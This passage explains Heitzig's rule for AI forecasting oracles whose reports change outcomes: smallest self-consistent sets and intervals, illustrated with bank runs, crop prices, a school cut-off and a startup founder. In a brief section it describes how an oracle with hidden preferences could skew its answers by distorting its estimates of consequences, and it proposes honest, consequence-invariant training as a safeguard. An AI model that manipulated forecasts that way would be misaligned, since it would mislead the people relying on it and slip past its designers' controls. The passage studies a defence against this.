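To see why, call C sealed if F(C) lies inside C, so that no reading of the answer leads outside it. The set of all probabilities is sealed. Let M be the intersection of all the sealed sets. M lies inside each sealed set C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. Since F(M) lies inside every sealed set, it lies inside M. Then F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is also sealed and contains M. Hence F(M) = M. Any other fixed point is sealed and therefore contains M.

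Unlike the 1954 proof, this one needs no assumption about the response to the report, and it singles out one answer. If the report has no effect on the event, M contains only the true probability. M includes every probability from 0 to 100 percent only if no smaller set is strongly self-consistent. The rule depends only on which sets contain which others, so it favors neither high nor low probabilities.

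### From the baseline to the equilibrium

The smallest set can have gaps, so Heitzig also considers requiring the answer to be an interval. He proves that the smallest self-consistent interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that retraining would reach from there, provided two conditions hold. The first is that the response R is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises. The second, which he calls the no-overshoot condition, is that announcing a range never leads to a probability outside those that the single forecasts in the range would cause.

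Suppose the chance of a run is 40 percent when the newspaper publishes nothing. The answer must then include 40 percent. A reader might adopt that figure as the forecast, which would cause a 35.5 percent chance of a run, so the answer must include 35.5 percent too. The same reasoning adds 30.4, 25.0 and 19.9 percent, and so on toward 10 percent. No values outside 10 to 40 percent are needed, because any single forecast in that range causes a probability between 10 and 35.5 percent. The oracle therefore reports "10 to 40 percent".

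If the baseline is 70 percent, the values rise from 70 to 71.8, 73.8 and 75.9 percent and approach 90, so the oracle reports "70 to 90 percent". (The bank's R falls very slightly for forecasts below 0.7 percent, but neither range extends that far.)

Self-consistent intervals also exist when R falls or jumps, although they need not end at an equilibrium. Without a forecast, the school with the cut-off gives no extra help, so the baseline is 73 percent. A forecast of 73 percent leads to an outcome of 78 percent, and a forecast of 78 percent leads to an outcome of 73 percent. The answer "73 to 78 percent" is therefore correct and fairly precise, even though no single-number forecast would have come true. The school still has to decide how to act on a range that includes its cut-off.

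Heitzig extends the method to quantities other than probabilities, so it applies to crop prices. In the farm market with a slope of −0.5, if the price would average 100 dollars without a forecast, the method gives a range of 70 to 100 dollars, which extends below the equilibrium of 80 because farmers overreact. With a slope of −1.2, the range is 32 to 120 dollars, the same range that Guesnerie's farmers could not narrow by reasoning.

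### The founder's question

Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, and both their money and her effort depend on it. The self-fulfilling forecasts are 10, 80 and 90 percent, and the baseline is 40 percent. An answer given as a range unsettles her, and the wider the range, the closer the chance of success moves to 40 percent. If the oracle announces 10 to 90 percent, the chance of success is about 41 percent.

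The smallest strongly self-consistent set in this case contains every value from 10 to about 26 percent, plus isolated values including 27, 31 and 40 percent. The set has gaps because her dislike of wide ranges violates the no-overshoot condition. If the answer has to be an interval, it becomes 10 to 40 percent.

Neither answer includes 80 or 90 percent, although those forecasts would also come true. A forecast of 40 percent leads down to 10, and the procedure never reaches the better outcomes. Heitzig therefore offers an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-fulfilling forecast. For the founder, this set runs from 10 to 90 percent.

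He rejects a third possibility, an interval from the baseline to the nearest stable fixed point. If the bank's baseline were 55 percent, the nearest stable fixed point would be 90 percent, so the interval would be 55 to 90 percent. But a reader who adopted 55 percent would cause a 53.8 percent chance of a run, which is outside that interval.

### What a neutral rule does to the bank

The table compares Heitzig's two variants with a Scaffold that picks the self-fulfilling forecast with the lowest chance of a run, assuming the no-overshoot condition holds.

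| Rule | Answer if the baseline is 40% | Resulting chance of a run | Answer if the baseline is 70% | Resulting chance of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold that minimizes runs | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Smallest interval | 10–40% | 10–35.5% | 70–90% | 71.8–90% |
| Even-handed interval | 10–90% | 10–90% | 10–90% | 10–90% |

The smallest interval makes a run more likely than silence would if the baseline is 70 percent, and less likely if it is 40 percent. The rule doesn't favor either outcome, but it reinforces whichever way depositors were already leaning. A Scaffold with the right criterion would calm nervous depositors, but one with the wrong criterion could alarm calm ones. Heitzig's rule cannot select an answer for its effect on depositors, which is its main advantage if one distrusts the people who write the criteria.

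The baseline matters most near the tipping point. The smallest interval is 10 to 59 percent if the baseline is 59 percent, but 61 to 90 percent if it is 61. A newspaper that always publishes a forecast never observes what happens without one, so it can't check an estimate of the baseline to within two points. Likewise, the oracle can check its estimate of the reaction to a report only if it makes that report. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

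An oracle with hidden preferences could therefore still influence the answer by distorting its estimates of what would happen after other reports. The rule removes the choice only if the oracle makes those estimates honestly, so it needs something like consequence-invariant training. Heitzig proposes combining the rule with such training. A network trained only for accuracy would estimate f, a separate search would find the smallest set, and no training signal would pass from the search back to the network. He suggests this to Bengio and colleagues as a way for their Scaffold to break ties without discretion, though the Scaffold releases one number and his rule produces a set.

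The designer still has to choose between the narrow and the even-handed variant, and Heitzig leaves open which is better. The designer makes this choice once, before anyone asks a question, so it is harder to abuse than a choice made case by case. But its effects aren't neutral, since a designer who expects questions about nervous banks can foresee what the narrow variant will do to those banks.

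The no-overshoot condition may also fail at a bank. Suppose that any range wider than 20 points alarms depositors and makes the chance of a run 65 percent. With a baseline of 40 percent, the answer has to widen toward 10 percent, and once it is more than 20 points wide, it must also include 65 percent. A forecast of 65 percent leads toward 90 percent, so the smallest interval is 10 to 90 percent, as in the even-handed variant.

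Some readers can still use a wide answer. A regulator who steps in only when the chance of a run might exceed 50 percent can rely on "10 to 40 percent", because the whole range is below that threshold. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could similarly check the highest probability of harm in the set. But a depositor at Diamond's bank, who should withdraw if the chance of a run is above about 35 percent, can't tell from that range whether to withdraw.

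Readers who need a single number will pick one themselves or take it from someone else. If a headline writer shortens "10 to 40 percent" to 10 percent, the chance of a run is 10 percent, and if the writer picks 40, the chance is 35.5 percent. With the even-handed answer of 10 to 90 percent, the writer can choose whether a run is unlikely or probable.
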